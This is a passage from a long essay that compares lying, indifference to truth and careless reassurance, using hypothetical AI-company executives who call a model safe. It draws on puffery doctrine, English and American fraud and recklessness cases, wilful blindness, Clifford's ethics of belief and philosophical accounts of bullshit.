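A company may say that its products are safe only because every other company does, and silence would suggest that it had something to hide. People tell their colleagues they are "fine" for much the same reason. So the fact that companies pay people to write such sentences does not prove that the sentences have an effect.

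The American legal doctrine of puffery resembles this view. Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable person is expected to rely on it, and a company is generally not liable for it. The doctrine began as a defence to ordinary fraud claims, where it protected sellers from liability for "dealers' talk". The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in 2009 that every federal appeals court to consider the defence in securities cases, where investors sue over misleading statements, had accepted it.

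The Ford case shows how broadly the doctrine can apply. The investors complained about more than a dozen general statements, including that Ford was "a worldwide leader in automotive safety" and that it wanted customers to feel safe in their vehicles at all times. The Sixth Circuit held that no reasonable investor would think such statements much changed the information already available. It said that "all public companies praise their products and their objectives", and quoted another court's description of such statements as "numbingly familiar to the marketplace".

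But the court applied a standard for what a reasonable investor would find important. It did not measure how many people believed Ford, and it said that the statements would not count "even if they were misleading". A car buyer with no interest in Ford's share price might have taken them differently. The doctrine therefore only weakly supports the claim that nobody is deceived, although it does show that judges find the claim plausible when the audience is investors and the statements are vague praise.

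### When discounting fails

The Sixth Circuit soon decided a case about the tyre maker, *City of Monroe Employees Retirement System v. Bridgestone Corporation* (2005). Investors had sued Bridgestone, which owned Firestone, over a series of reassuring statements. The court again dismissed most of them as puffery, including "full confidence" in the tyres and even "these are safe tires". It made an exception for the sentence about objective data, because that sentence claimed that evidence supported a conclusion, and a jury could test that claim.

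According to the investors' complaint, which the court had to assume was true at that stage, Firestone had run random high-speed durability tests in 1996. In one, 18 of 129 tyres failed because the tread separated. In two others, 31 of 229 and 8 of 18 failed, for a total of 57 failures among 376 tyres, or about 15 percent. Firestone argued that investors "routinely discounted" opinions like the one in its press release. The court disagreed, holding that a jury could take the sentence to imply that Firestone had a reasonable basis for its belief and knew of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermined it.

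Firestone also argued that the market already knew that others doubted the tyres. The court replied that hearing about doubts is different from having the test data, the injury claims and the reports of deaths abroad. Firestone announced a recall on 9 August, and over about the next six weeks Bridgestone's shares lost more than a third of their value. The court thought this strongly suggested that investors had not known the full extent of the problem. The fall shows that investors had learned little from general scepticism, but not how many had believed the press release, because it must also have reflected the expected cost of the recall and of lawsuits.

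Bob's friends can look at his face or notice that he has not got out of bed, but a driver who distrusted Firestone could not see inside the tyre, and the public cannot test an unreleased AI model. People who ignore such an assurance still do not know whether the product is dangerous.

They also cannot solve this problem by discounting every assurance by the average error rate. Suppose half of all AI companies test carefully and call a model safe only if it is, while the other half call every model safe. Each group builds a hundred models, of which twenty are dangerous. The careful companies give 80 assurances, all true, and the indifferent ones give 100, of which 20 are false. A listener who knows these figures but cannot tell the companies apart will think that a model described as safe has a one in nine chance of being dangerous. That estimate is correct on average, but it is too low for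 the indifferent companies, whose models are dangerous one time in five, and too high for the careful ones, which lose some of the trust they have earned.

Courts have been less willing to assume that buyers discount a safety claim. In *Hernandez v. Radio Systems* (2023), a man said that a "PetSafe" electric collar had burned holes in his dog's neck, and the maker argued that "safe" was puffery. According to Mondaq's *Is A Claim That Your Product Is*, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case because health and safety claims are ordinarily important to consumers, and a buyer may reasonably rely on them. The court also rejected the argument that warnings on the packaging and in the manuals would have corrected the impression. One court therefore found "safe tires" too vague to matter to an investor, while another treated "safe" as a factual claim when the listener was a dog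 owner. The difference makes sense if the test is what the listener has to decide, because an investor can limit his risk by spreading his money over many companies, and a dog owner has no similar way to limit the risk to his dog.

Social media companies have met the same difficulty. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer protection law in a suit that accused it of misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. According to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $375 million in New Mexico trial*, a lawyer for Meta told the jury that the company's disclosures meant it "did not knowingly and intentionally lie to the public". The jury still ordered Meta to pay that amount, and Meta said it would appeal. A later briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice listed "deceptive safety claims" among the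 state's allegations and put the total at $942 million after a second phase of the trial.

Florida's attorney general has taken a similar line against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In September 2026 he asked a court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop the company "misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability, and accuracy", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI's spokesman pointed to its recent decision to pause training of its most capable models until it has more safeguards. The request makes sense only if some people in Florida believe what the company says about safety.

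Officials may also act on an assurance they only half believe. A regulator with a small staff has to choose which companies to investigate first, and a firm statement that a model passed its tests may move the company down the list. A hospital choosing software may have little other evidence. Discounting an assurance works best for phrases like "we take safety very seriously", when the listener has nothing to decide or can find out some other way. The fourth executive, however, said that a particular model was safe to release, at a time when other people had to decide whether to use it.

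## The view that indifference to truth is a form of fraud and as bad as lying

Frankfurt and Webber rank bullshit differently, but both distinguish it from lying. Supporters of a third view doubt that the distinction matters much. When an executive tells the public that a model is safe, she asks people to take her word for it. In their view, she cheats those people if she does not believe what she says, whether she thinks it is false or has no belief either way. English judges reached a similar conclusion in the 1880s, in lawsuits against company directors who had raised money with false statements.

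### Liars who do not care about the truth

Frankfurt originally treated lying and bullshit as distinct, but in a 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, which Stokke and Fallis quote, he conceded that the two can overlap. He presumed that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring about the truth. If they also happen to know something bad about the product and say what they know to be false, he wrote, they are "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

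Stokke and Fallis give a purer example than Louise, the umbrella seller, of someone who bullshits while lying. In their example, Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator tells the story of George Washington chopping down a cherry tree, although she has researched his life and firmly believes the story is false. She is lying, but she is also bullshitting, because she does not care whether anyone believes the story, whereas Louise needs her customer to believe her about the rain. At the other extreme, children who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun cannot be indifferent to the truth, because the joke works only if the directions are false.

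Philosophers mostly agree about the orator and the children, but they disagree about Louise and about Jerry, who invented a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation. Stokke and Fallis describe three positions:

- Both are bullshitting as well as lying, because each says something false for the sake of another goal, such as money or a quiet evening. Fallis defended this position in 2015.
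- Neither is bullshitting, because each wants the hearer to accept a particular answer that the speaker believes to be false. Stokke and Fallis held this in 2017, and Easwaran's definition has the same result.
- Louise is bullshitting and Jerry is not, because only her reasons for speaking would have been the same whatever she believed. This is the position that Stokke and Fallis now tentatively favour.

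The first position weakens Frankfurt's ranking the most. If nearly every liar is also indifferent to the truth, it makes no sense to ask whether indifference is worse than lying, only whether indifference is worse with or without a belief that the statement is false. But none of the three positions implies that the fourth executive, who read no test results, lied. They show at most that some or most liars are indifferent, which does not imply that indifferent speakers are lying.

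### Saying what one does not believe

The fourth executive is a liar only under a wider definition of lying, such as Carson's, in which not believing the statement is enough. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, points out that this definition makes bullshitting a kind of lying, and suggests that the definition may be too broad. Several philosophers, including Stokke, prefer to class bullshitting as a way of misleading people.

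Marsili discusses a political leader, George, who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. George is clearly lying if he is certain it has none. The case is harder if he thinks it probably has none, and harder still if he has no idea. Carson considered counting George as a liar only if he thinks his statement is at least probably false. Marsili objects that "probably" sets an arbitrary threshold, because if 75 percent confidence that a statement is false is enough for lying, it is hard to see why 60 percent is not. Marsili prefers to ask whether the speaker is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

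On either of these narrower tests, the fourth executive is not lying, because she has never weighed the question. But more executives would count as lying than one might expect, because "safe" is a claim about risk. Suppose an executive thinks a model probably won't help someone make a biological weapon, but puts the chance that it will at one in ten. Hardly anyone would call such a model safe, so she can be nearly certain that the sentence "it is safe" is false, and if she says it anyway, she is lying. An executive can therefore be unsure whether a disaster will happen and still have a belief about whether the product is safe.

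The moral case for equal blame does not depend on an agreed definition. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, called lying "essentially a breach of faith" because a liar gets her hearers to trust that she believes what she is saying. They apply this both to a speaker who believes that her statement is false and to one who merely believes that it is not true. The fourth executive invites the same trust as the first, who lied about failed tests, and is no more entitled to it.

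The first executive deceives people in one way that the fourth does not. She wants them to believe something about the model that she thinks is false, while the fourth wants them to believe something she has not checked against her own view of the truth. Anyone who thinks the two are equally bad must say that this extra deception adds little to the wrong. That is easier to accept if the main complaint against a liar is that she abused her hearers' trust than if it is that she knowingly misled them.

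### Directors who misstated why they wanted a loan

Under the English law of deceit, a person who loses money by relying on a false statement can sue whoever made it, but must show that the speaker was dishonest. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a Court of Appeal case, a company's directors had invited the public to lend it money. The directors said in a circular that the loan would pay for building work, horses and vans, and for developing the supply of fish, but the company needed the money for pressing debts.

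The directors argued that they had only stated an intention. Lord Justice Bowen replied that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", although it is very difficult to prove. The three judges ruled against the directors without agreeing on what the directors had known. Lord Justice Fry concluded that they knew the statement was false. Bowen found only that they had made it "so recklessly as to be fraudulent in the eye of the law", and would not say that they had made it knowingly.

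This disagreement did not affect the result, because Bowen thought it dishonest to make a statement recklessly in order to influence someone. The same reasoning would apply to an executive who told investors that she was raising money for safety testing when her company needed it for overdue bills. A court would not have to decide whether she knew about the bills or had never cared what the money was for.

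### The tramway prospectus

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Derry v. Peek* (1889). An Act of Parliament had allowed the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company to pull its trams with animals, or with steam power if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus saying that the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power, instead of horses", but did not mention that steam required the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused to allow steam except on parts of the line, the company went out of business, and Peek sued five directors.

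The trial judge believed the directors and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Herschell said in the main judgment that a person commits fraud by making a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false".

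Herschell thought that the third way was an instance of the second, because someone who does not care whether a statement is true "can have no real belief" in it. He added that someone who knowingly says something false obviously lacks honest belief too, so a single definition, making a false statement without honestly believing it, probably covers all three forms of fraud. He reasoned that anyone who makes a statement for others to act on vouches for her own belief in it. Lord Bramwell, another of the judges, called a man who speaks without regard for truth or falsity "a rogue".

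If the fourth executive has no belief about her model, this rule treats her the same way it treats the first. Saying that she meant no harm would not help her, because Herschell held that motive is irrelevant once a claimant has proved fraud. Some Canadian courts have required proof that the speaker intended to deceive, and an indifferent speaker might not have intended to. Hoyano argues in *Lies, Recklessness and Deception* that this requirement is a mistake. English courts still work from the 1889 decision, and Hill (2025) notes in *Tort of Deceit (Collatory Case)* that the Court of Appeal considered it in 2013 when restating the elements of deceit.

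### Why an unreasonable belief is not fraud

Herschell said the Court of Appeal had wrongly treated "without care whether it is true or false" as if it meant "without any reasonable ground for believing it". A person can be careless in reaching a belief and still honestly hold it. The third executive, who skimmed a summary and came to believe that the model was safe, is careless in this way. Herschell allowed that such a person may deserve blame, but not for fraud.

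Bowen explained the point again in *Angus v Clifford* (1891). He said that "not caring" means indifference to the truth, not a failure to take care, and that it is wrong because it involves "a wilful disregard of the importance of truth". He warned that people who forget this will confuse the evidence of dishonesty, which is often gross carelessness, with dishonesty itself.

Unreasonableness still matters as evidence. Herschell could imagine a belief so baseless that a court would conclude the speaker had never held it. Suppose the third executive's summary had said "failed" in large red letters at the top. If she told a court that she had read it and believed the model was safe, the court might well decide she was lying. But if the judges were convinced she had misread it, they would have to clear her of fraud, however foolish the mistake.

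Distinguishing carelessness from fraud left investors with less protection, and two of the judges considered whether Parliament should add some. Bramwell suggested a law under which companies would guarantee the statements in a prospectus unless they expressly declined to, but he feared it would deter respectable people from promoting companies. He did not want promoters to feel safe, and he described them as "sometimes dishonest, sometimes over sanguine". Herschell thought there was a good case for requiring directors to take reasonable care over what they tell investors, but he said Parliament should create that duty and judges should not stretch the meaning of fraud.

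### Were the tramway directors indifferent?

The directors won because the judges believed them. One director, Wilde, was a barrister who also sat on the board of a London tramway company. He testified that he knew about the condition but thought the Board of Trade had practically consented, since it had seen plans that mentioned mechanical power and had not objected. Another, Moore, had relied on the company's solicitors, who said everything was in order for the use of steam. Even the Board's own inspector later wrote that the Act gave the company authority to use mechanical power over all its lines. Bramwell added that the directors had little reason to hide the condition, because investors would probably have bought shares even if the prospectus had mentioned it.

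Peek's lawyers had argued that at least one director, William Derry, was much like our fourth executive because he had never troubled to consider whether the statement was true. Herschell found Derry's evidence "somewhat confused", but accepted that he had thought consent would follow as a matter of course and that the need for it had not crossed his mind when the prospectus came out. Four of the five directors had also taken money from the scheme's promoters, and Herschell said this exposed them to the suspicion that they were ready to put whatever the promoters wanted before the public.

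The American legal scholar Samuel Williston argued in *Sec 1513 Conscious Error Without Fraud* that the directors must have known their statement was untrue. On the most favourable view, he thought, the courts had found that the directors considered the untruth unimportant. That sounds much like indifference. In the directors' defence, a person who leaves out a condition she thinks is a formality may still care whether the rest is true, and would include the condition if she realised it mattered. An executive who said that her model had passed every test, but not that it had done so only with a safety filter switched on, could be indifferent or could honestly regard the filter as a detail, depending on whether she would have mentioned it had she known that customers could remove it.

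Herschell's rule also does not cover every case of indifference. He assumed that indifferent speakers have no real belief, but on Stokke and Fallis's account they can have one. A founder who has always been certain that her models are safe, but never opens a test report and would give the same assurance even if she had doubts, is indifferent to the truth. However, she is not committing fraud, because fraud in law depends on whether she believed her statement, not on whether the belief guided her. The fourth executive could therefore escape liability for fraud if a court accepted her vague feeling that her model is fine as an honest belief.

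Lord Kenyon's reasoning in *Haycraft v Creasy*, an older case that Herschell discussed, offers a way to hold such speakers responsible. A man had assured a lender "of my own knowledge" that a certain woman was creditworthy, and that the lender could trust her "with perfect safety". Kenyon thought this was fraud, because the man had claimed to know something he did not. The other judges took his words as a strong expression of an opinion he honestly held, and the man won. On Kenyon's approach, the founder would commit fraud if she said "I know that this model is safe" without having looked at any evidence, because she would be making a false claim about herself. That seems to describe what she did correctly. It is also close to Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter misrepresents what she is up to, although Kenyon would have considered that misrepresentation a lie.

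### What equal liability shows about blame

These cases do not show that an indifferent statement is always as wrong as a lie. Damages for deceit compensate people for their losses, and an investor who loses £1,000 because of a statement has lost the same amount whether the speaker disbelieved it or never considered whether it was true. Herschell quoted Lord Cairns, a judge in an earlier case, as saying that people who make assertions in ignorance are as responsible as liars "in a civil point of view". According to Herschell, Cairns also said this was not fraud "in the more invidious sense", apparently because the speakers did not intend to cheat anyone.

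The law of deceit also puts very different liars into one category. In *Polhill v Walter*, a jury found that the defendant had no corrupt motive, but the court still held him liable for a statement he knew to be untrue. Someone who lies to be helpful is as liable as a swindler, although few people would blame them equally. So when judges put the indifferent speaker in the same category, they show that her statement is dishonest, but leave open whether she is as blameworthy as a typical liar.

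A claim for deceit also requires a false statement and a loss. If the fourth executive's model happens to be safe, nobody can sue her for calling it safe, even though she misled her listeners about whether she honestly believed it. Supporters of equal blame need to say that she acted just as badly in that case. That is a reasonable judgment of her character and her treatment of the public, but they cannot base it on the law of deceit.

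### Recklessness in American law

American courts also punish reckless statements, but they do not always use "reckless" in Herschell's sense. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under the main federal rule against securities fraud must prove more than negligence, but it left open whether recklessness would be enough. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted recklessness the next year in *Sundstrand Corp. v. Sun Chemical Corp.* It required an extreme departure from ordinary care that created a danger of misleading investors. The defendant had to have known of the danger, or it had to be so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

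Other appeals courts adopted similar tests, though they differed over how reckless a defendant had to be. The Supreme Court noted this agreement in *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007) and again declined to settle the question. Under the Seventh Circuit's test, the fourth executive would probably be reckless if she gave her assurance to investors. A company head who vouches for test results without looking at them departs far from ordinary care, and it is hard to see how she could miss the danger of misleading people. Her vague feeling that the model was fine would help her less than under Herschell's rule, because what was obvious matters under this test as well as what she believed.

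Defamation law is much more lenient toward her. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a Louisiana politician had read out on television a union member's allegations, which falsely implied that a deputy sheriff had taken money from a union official. The politician knew nothing about the deputy firsthand and had not checked the allegations. A public official who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or showed "reckless disregard" for the truth. The Supreme Court held that failing to investigate did not meet this standard, and that there had to be evidence that the speaker actually had serious doubts.

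The fourth executive has no serious doubts because she has not thought about the matter. If courts applied this standard to safety assurances, she would be better off not reading the report than reading enough of it to become worried. The Supreme Court recognised that its test might reward ignorance, but accepted this because it feared that a stricter rule would frighten people out of criticising officials. Its leniency is therefore weak evidence of how much blame an unconcerned speaker deserves. The Court also warned that claims of good faith would be unconvincing from someone who had made a story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or repeated something wildly improbable.

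The same executive could therefore be liable for fraud under the English rule, probably reckless in a securities case, and not reckless under the standard for defaming an official. Judges agree that the law can treat indifference to truth as being as bad as lying, but not on what counts as indifference.

### Knowledge, recklessness and danger to other people

Criminal law is a better guide to blame than the law of damages, because it grades offences by how seriously the offender did wrong. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least serious: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

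This ranking puts knowledge above recklessness, but it may not refute the claim of equal blame, because the Code applies its terms separately to each part of an offence. An executive can have one state of mind about whether her statement is false and another about whether anyone will be hurt. If we borrow the Code's terms for the four executives, whose models are all dangerous, we get the following results.

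| Executive | Whether the statement is false | Whether other people will be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| First: read the failed tests | Knowledge | Usually recklessness; knowledge if she is practically certain of harm |
| Second: relied on careful tests | No fault | No fault |
| Third: skimmed a summary | Negligence | Negligence |
| Fourth: read nothing | Recklessness if she is aware of a serious chance that it is false; otherwise negligence | Recklessness if she is aware of a serious risk; otherwise negligence |

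The first executive knows that her statement is false, but she probably does not know that anyone will be hurt. She is risking other people's safety, and so is the fourth if she realises that models sometimes fail. They differ in how likely they think harm is. Suppose both know that one in five of their company's models is dangerous. The fourth thinks there is a one in five chance that she is releasing a dangerous model, while the first has read the report and knows that this model is dangerous. That is a good reason to blame the first more for a single release. But if the fourth gives five such assurances, she should expect to vouch for one dangerous model, the same number as a liar who covers up a single failure.

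If the fourth executive cares so little about the people at risk that the danger never occurs to her, the Code counts her as merely negligent, because she has not consciously disregarded it. It is hard to accept that this puts her on the same level as the third executive, who at least opened the summary. Someone who thinks that indifference is as bad as lying could fairly say that the Code, though it measures awareness well, is a poor measure of concern.

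The Code partly corrects this for killings. It normally treats a reckless killing as manslaughter, but as murder if the killer showed extreme indifference to the value of human life. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Tison v. Arizona* (1987). Two brothers had helped their father, a convicted murderer, escape from prison with another inmate, and had given them guns. The escapees later shot dead a family of three and their niece, whose car the group had taken. The brothers did not fire, but the Court held, five to four, that the Constitution could allow death sentences for major participants in such a crime who showed reckless indifference to human life. The majority thought this indifference could be as shocking as an intention to kill.

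The fourth executive might come close to this if she knew that her model could help someone start a pandemic and still did not bother to ask about the tests. Her attitude to the lives at stake would then be no better than that of most liars, who do not want anyone to die either. But the brothers had armed a man they knew to be a murderer, and the Court spoke about indifference to life. An executive can be indifferent to whether a sentence is true and still care about the public in a lazy way. She may, for instance, trust her engineers to stop any launch that would kill people. She is still vouching for something she has not checked, but *Tison* gives no reason to rank her with someone who knows that the launch is dangerous.

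### Choosing not to know

An executive may also avoid the test results because she suspects they are bad. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had bought a rival's deep fryer, which was patented in the United States, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It asked a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied the design. The company could be liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew about the infringement, and it said it had not known.

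The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The Court found that the company met both conditions. It also rejected a lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. At least for this purpose, the Court distinguished indifference from deliberate efforts to avoid knowing.

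The fourth executive, as described so far, is on the indifferent side of that line. She has no strong suspicion about the results and did nothing to avoid them. But suppose the head of testing comes to her office looking worried and says they need to talk about the model. She tells him to put nothing in writing until after the launch, then announces that the model is safe. She would then meet both conditions. Herschell would also have called her a fraud, since he said that a speaker who "shut his eyes to the facts" or purposely avoided inquiry had no honest belief. She would have taken more trouble than many liars do, because she had to notice the danger and then arrange to be able to deny it.

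In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that courts may fairly treat wilfully ignorant people as if they had known, but only when their ignorance leaves them as blameworthy as someone who knew. By that standard, the reason for not looking matters a great deal. An executive who avoids a report so that she can later say nobody told her has used her ignorance for the same purpose as a lie, and it is hard to see why she should get any credit for not knowing. If she puts the report off because she cannot bear more bad news in a difficult week, she is less blameworthy, though the public is no safer. The original fourth executive never thought the report had anything to do with what she was going to say, so she did not avoid it for either reason.

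## The view that the wrong lies in reassuring without adequate evidence

Under Lord Herschell's rule, the fourth executive, who read nothing, can be guilty of fraud, but the third, who skimmed a summary and believed it, cannot. Supporters of the last of the four main views think this exaggerates the difference between the two executives. Both reassured people without adequate evidence. On this view, that is what they did wrong, and the fourth had even less evidence.

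### A shipowner who believed in his ship

The idea goes back at least to the Victorian mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. In his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), a shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends her to sea full of emigrants, and she sinks. Clifford accepts that the owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but still finds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2017). Clifford adds that the owner would have been no more innocent if the ship had arrived safely; he would "only have been not found out".

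If the shipowner had told his passengers that the ship was sound, he would not have been lying, because he believed it. Anyone who thinks he wronged them anyway must think the wrong lies in how he came to believe it.

However, the shipowner had doubts and stifled them, so he was not simply careless. He is somewhat like the executive who told her head of testing to put nothing in writing. The third executive had no doubts to stifle, so Clifford's verdict applies to her only if believing on weak evidence is enough for guilt without any self-deception. Clifford thought it was, and concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. *Clifford's Consequentialism*, a modern defence, concedes that counterexamples threaten such a sweeping claim, and argues for a more modest rule that believing without sufficient evidence is morally negligent or reckless.

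An obvious counterexample is a patient who believes against the odds that she will recover, since her belief harms nobody and may cheer her up. Safety assurances are less open to such counterexamples because other people act on them. A leader also has more control over what she says than over what she believes. The third executive perhaps could not help feeling confident after reading the summary, but she could have asked someone to check it before she spoke.

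### Three definitions

Three philosophers have built something like Clifford's idea into definitions of bullshit, because they think Frankfurt's definition leaves out sincere people. Kotzee would not apply the word to someone who is merely ignorant. But for judging safety assurances, it matters more whether these definitions identify a wrong than whether "bullshit" is the best name for it.

Johnson's *Bullshit Advertising* (2010) discusses a student who hands in a hopelessly confused essay that she could have improved with more work. Teachers call such essays bullshit. Yet the student does care about truth, because she wants a good grade and knows that she needs to write things that are true or could reasonably pass as true. Johnson concludes that the essence of bullshit is "culpable intellectual negligence" and defines a bullshitter as someone who meets four conditions:

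1. She asserts something, either openly or by implication.
2. In asserting it, or earlier in coming to accept it, she puts a competing interest ahead of any impartial interest in whether it is true.
3. She has no good excuse for doing so.
4. If she asserts it openly, she does not believe that it is false.

The last condition excludes lies. The second, because it includes the word "competing", does not cover people who simply have ordinary ambitions. A scientist who mainly wants to be famous may still do rigorous research, in which case her ambition has not competed with the truth. To explain the third condition, Johnson adapts the case of two Fox News journalists whom militants kidnapped in Gaza in 2006. If the kidnappers had forced the journalists at gunpoint to declare that a certain verse of the Koran was true, and the journalists had no idea what it said, the journalists would have had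 a complete excuse.

The fourth executive meets all four conditions, since she cared about the launch date instead of the truth and nobody was coercing her. The third executive's case depends on why she skimmed. If she hurried because she wanted the launch to go ahead, that wish affected how she formed her belief, and she was bullshitting even though she was sincere. If she had been up all night dealing with a fire at a data centre, she had some excuse, although she could have postponed the announcement. If she was merely lazy, it is less clear whether her wish for an easy afternoon counts as a competing interest, though the example of the student suggests that it does.

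Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, does not require a competing interest. He defines bullshit as a culpable lack of "epistemic conscientiousness", roughly the care people should take in forming and checking their beliefs. An astrologer may care a great deal whether horoscopes are true and still lack this conscientiousness, because he counts every success and explains away every failure. Since almost everybody is sometimes careless, Moberger requires some minimum degree of carelessness, which he thinks nobody can state precisely. His rule of thumb is to look for systematic errors, such as cherry-picking.

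The fourth executive is clearly careless enough to count, but one hurried reading may not be enough to include the third. She would be a stronger candidate if she regularly read only the favourable pages and always had an explanation for a failed test, such as that the testers had used an unrealistic question. Some such explanations are correct, but it would be a warning sign if she never asked whether the tests her models passed were unrealistic too.

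Moberger suggests in a note that producing bullshit may not be enough to make someone a bullshitter, because in ordinary usage "bullshitting" may require indifference. The third executive could therefore have given a bullshit assurance without being a bullshitter. Moberger also distinguishes failing to respond to evidence from being willing to deceive others, and regards only the second as a moral failing. An astrologer who keeps his horoscopes to himself is careless with evidence but wrongs nobody, so a supporter of this view must explain why the third executive has wronged the public.

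Briciu offers an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice thought that conversation is a cooperative activity with rules, or maxims, and that one of these is not to say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. Unless they have reason to think otherwise, hearers may assume that a speaker is following this rule, just as they may assume that someone with a plain gold ring on the ring finger is married. A speaker without adequate evidence should warn her hearers with a phrase like "apparently" or "there is a chance". The third executive gave no warning, so she let her hearers down even though she believed what she told them.

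Briciu defines bullshitting as communicating something while being careless about the evidence for it. Following the philosopher Alan White, he separates indifference from carelessness, much as Lord Justice Bowen did. A person may care very much about not passing on a deadly virus and still forget to take precautions. On this definition, both the third and fourth executives were bullshitting, though the fourth was careless because she was indifferent and the third was careless for some other reason.

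Marta Dynel thinks that speakers decide for themselves what evidence is adequate. On Briciu's account they do not, so the third executive could not defend herself by saying that a summary was good enough for her. Michael Wreen imagines an inventor who promotes a system for beating casinos. The inventor has studied for years and sincerely believes that the system is flawless, but it is full of silly mistakes. Wreen and Briciu both call what he says bullshit.

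The second executive, like the inventor, was sincere, hardworking and wrong. But she made an honest error, because her tests were careful and their flaw was hidden, while the inventor's mistakes were egregious. If any competent tester would have noticed the flaw at once, she would have been more like the inventor.

| What the definition requires | Third executive | Fourth executive |
|---|---|---|
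| Truth takes second place to a competing interest, without excuse | At fault if the launch or another interest made her hurry | At fault |
| A culpable lack of conscientiousness | At fault if her carelessness was serious enough | At fault |
| Carelessness toward the evidence | At fault | At fault |

Briciu's definition is the easiest to apply, because an investigator only has to compare what an executive said with the evidence she had. Johnson's also requires the investigator to find out what the executive wanted. But Briciu's is harsher, because it includes people who know too little about a subject to recognise good evidence. One of his examples is a parent who reads about vaccines on the internet and tells everybody that they cause autism. It seems too severe to blame all such parents fully, and Johnson's third condition would spare some of them. The head of an AI company has less excuse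 for not recognising good evidence, because she employs people who could tell her what it looks like.

### An indifferent executive with good evidence

On this view, an indifferent speaker who happens to have plenty of evidence does nothing wrong. Suppose that a fifth executive's lawyers make her read a thorough set of tests, which show that her model is safe. She announces that it is safe, but would have done so whatever the tests showed. Stokke and Fallis would say that the truth did not guide her. She seems to be an exception to Briciu's claim that anyone who is indifferent to the evidence is bound to be careless with it, since she took care because her lawyers insisted.

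Supporters of this view could say that she gave the public everything it was owed. Her attitude is a good reason to worry about her next announcement, when the lawyers may not be there, but it did not wrong anyone this time. If a company always made its leader read the tests and blocked any statement they did not support, it would hardly matter to the public whether she cared. Frankfurt would still object that she was pretending to report the facts, which is true, but it is hard to see what her hearers lost by it.

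The view must also explain why some careless assurances are worse than others. The most plausible measures are how far the evidence fell short, how easily the speaker could have got more, and how much harm a false assurance could do. The third executive had slightly more evidence than the fourth, but if she misread "failed" as "passed", her glance at the summary gave the public no protection. An indifferent remark about a model that suggests recipes is less serious than a sincere but careless one about a model that can design viruses.

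None of this implies that careless assurances are as bad as lies. Johnson considers bullshit less bad than lying on both utilitarian and Kantian grounds. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by their expected consequences, bullshit is less harmful because it is less likely than a lie to be false. For a follower of Immanuel Kant, it is less vicious because the speaker does not deliberately give false information to people who need true information to make their own choices, although she cares more about a sale than about whether they get the truth. Johnson also thinks that bullshit is more insidious than lying because it is harder for people and legal systems to recognise and therefore to resist.

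The utilitarian reason is weaker for safety assurances than for most advertising, because the expected harm depends on how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. If most of her company's models are safe, the fourth executive's statements will often be correct, but a careless speaker has no way of knowing whether the next model could start a pandemic. The Kantian reason is stronger, since the first executive set out to make people believe something false.

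### The man who watched a documentary

In *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, Cova objects that definitions of this kind would cover too much. He imagines John, who generally trusts television documentaries. In one version, John watches a documentary claiming that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in another he watches one explaining that homeopathy does not work. Either way, he believes what he hears and later repeats it in conversation without checking.

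Cova thinks that John is bullshitting in the first version but that it would be weird to say so in the second, although John was equally careful in both. A definition based on how people reach their claims has to treat the two versions alike. If John is bullshitting in both, then so are most people most of the time, since they check no more than he does. Much of this bullshit would also be impossible to recognise, because someone who accepts evolution after years of study may say the same things as someone who once saw a programme about it.

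The natural reply is that people owe different amounts of evidence in different situations. Briciu says that a reliable newspaper is good enough evidence for a remark about two political parties bickering, but that anyone who judges a scientific hypothesis must follow the norms of the field. He also discusses Stella, a creationist teacher who says that God created the species. She may simply be affirming her faith if she says this in a private conversation about her religion, but in a biology seminar or a courtroom she would be claiming knowledge and would need evidence.

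How much evidence John needs also depends on his role and the stakes. A documentary from a reputable channel may be enough for either claim when he is chatting with friends, but for neither if he is a pharmacist talking to a cancer patient. The patient could fairly call him careless even if he happened to be right.

This does not fully answer Cova, who wants an account of what people ordinarily call bullshit. It implies that John may not be bullshitting when he tells his friends that homeopathy cures cancer, and many people would disagree. Moberger's distinction between producing bullshit and bullshitting helps a little, because the documentary makers may have produced bullshit that John innocently repeated. But Cova's symmetry is not a problem for an account of blame, because two people who were equally careless and faced the same stakes were equally at fault. Clifford's shipowner, for example,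 would have been just as much at fault if the ship had reached port.

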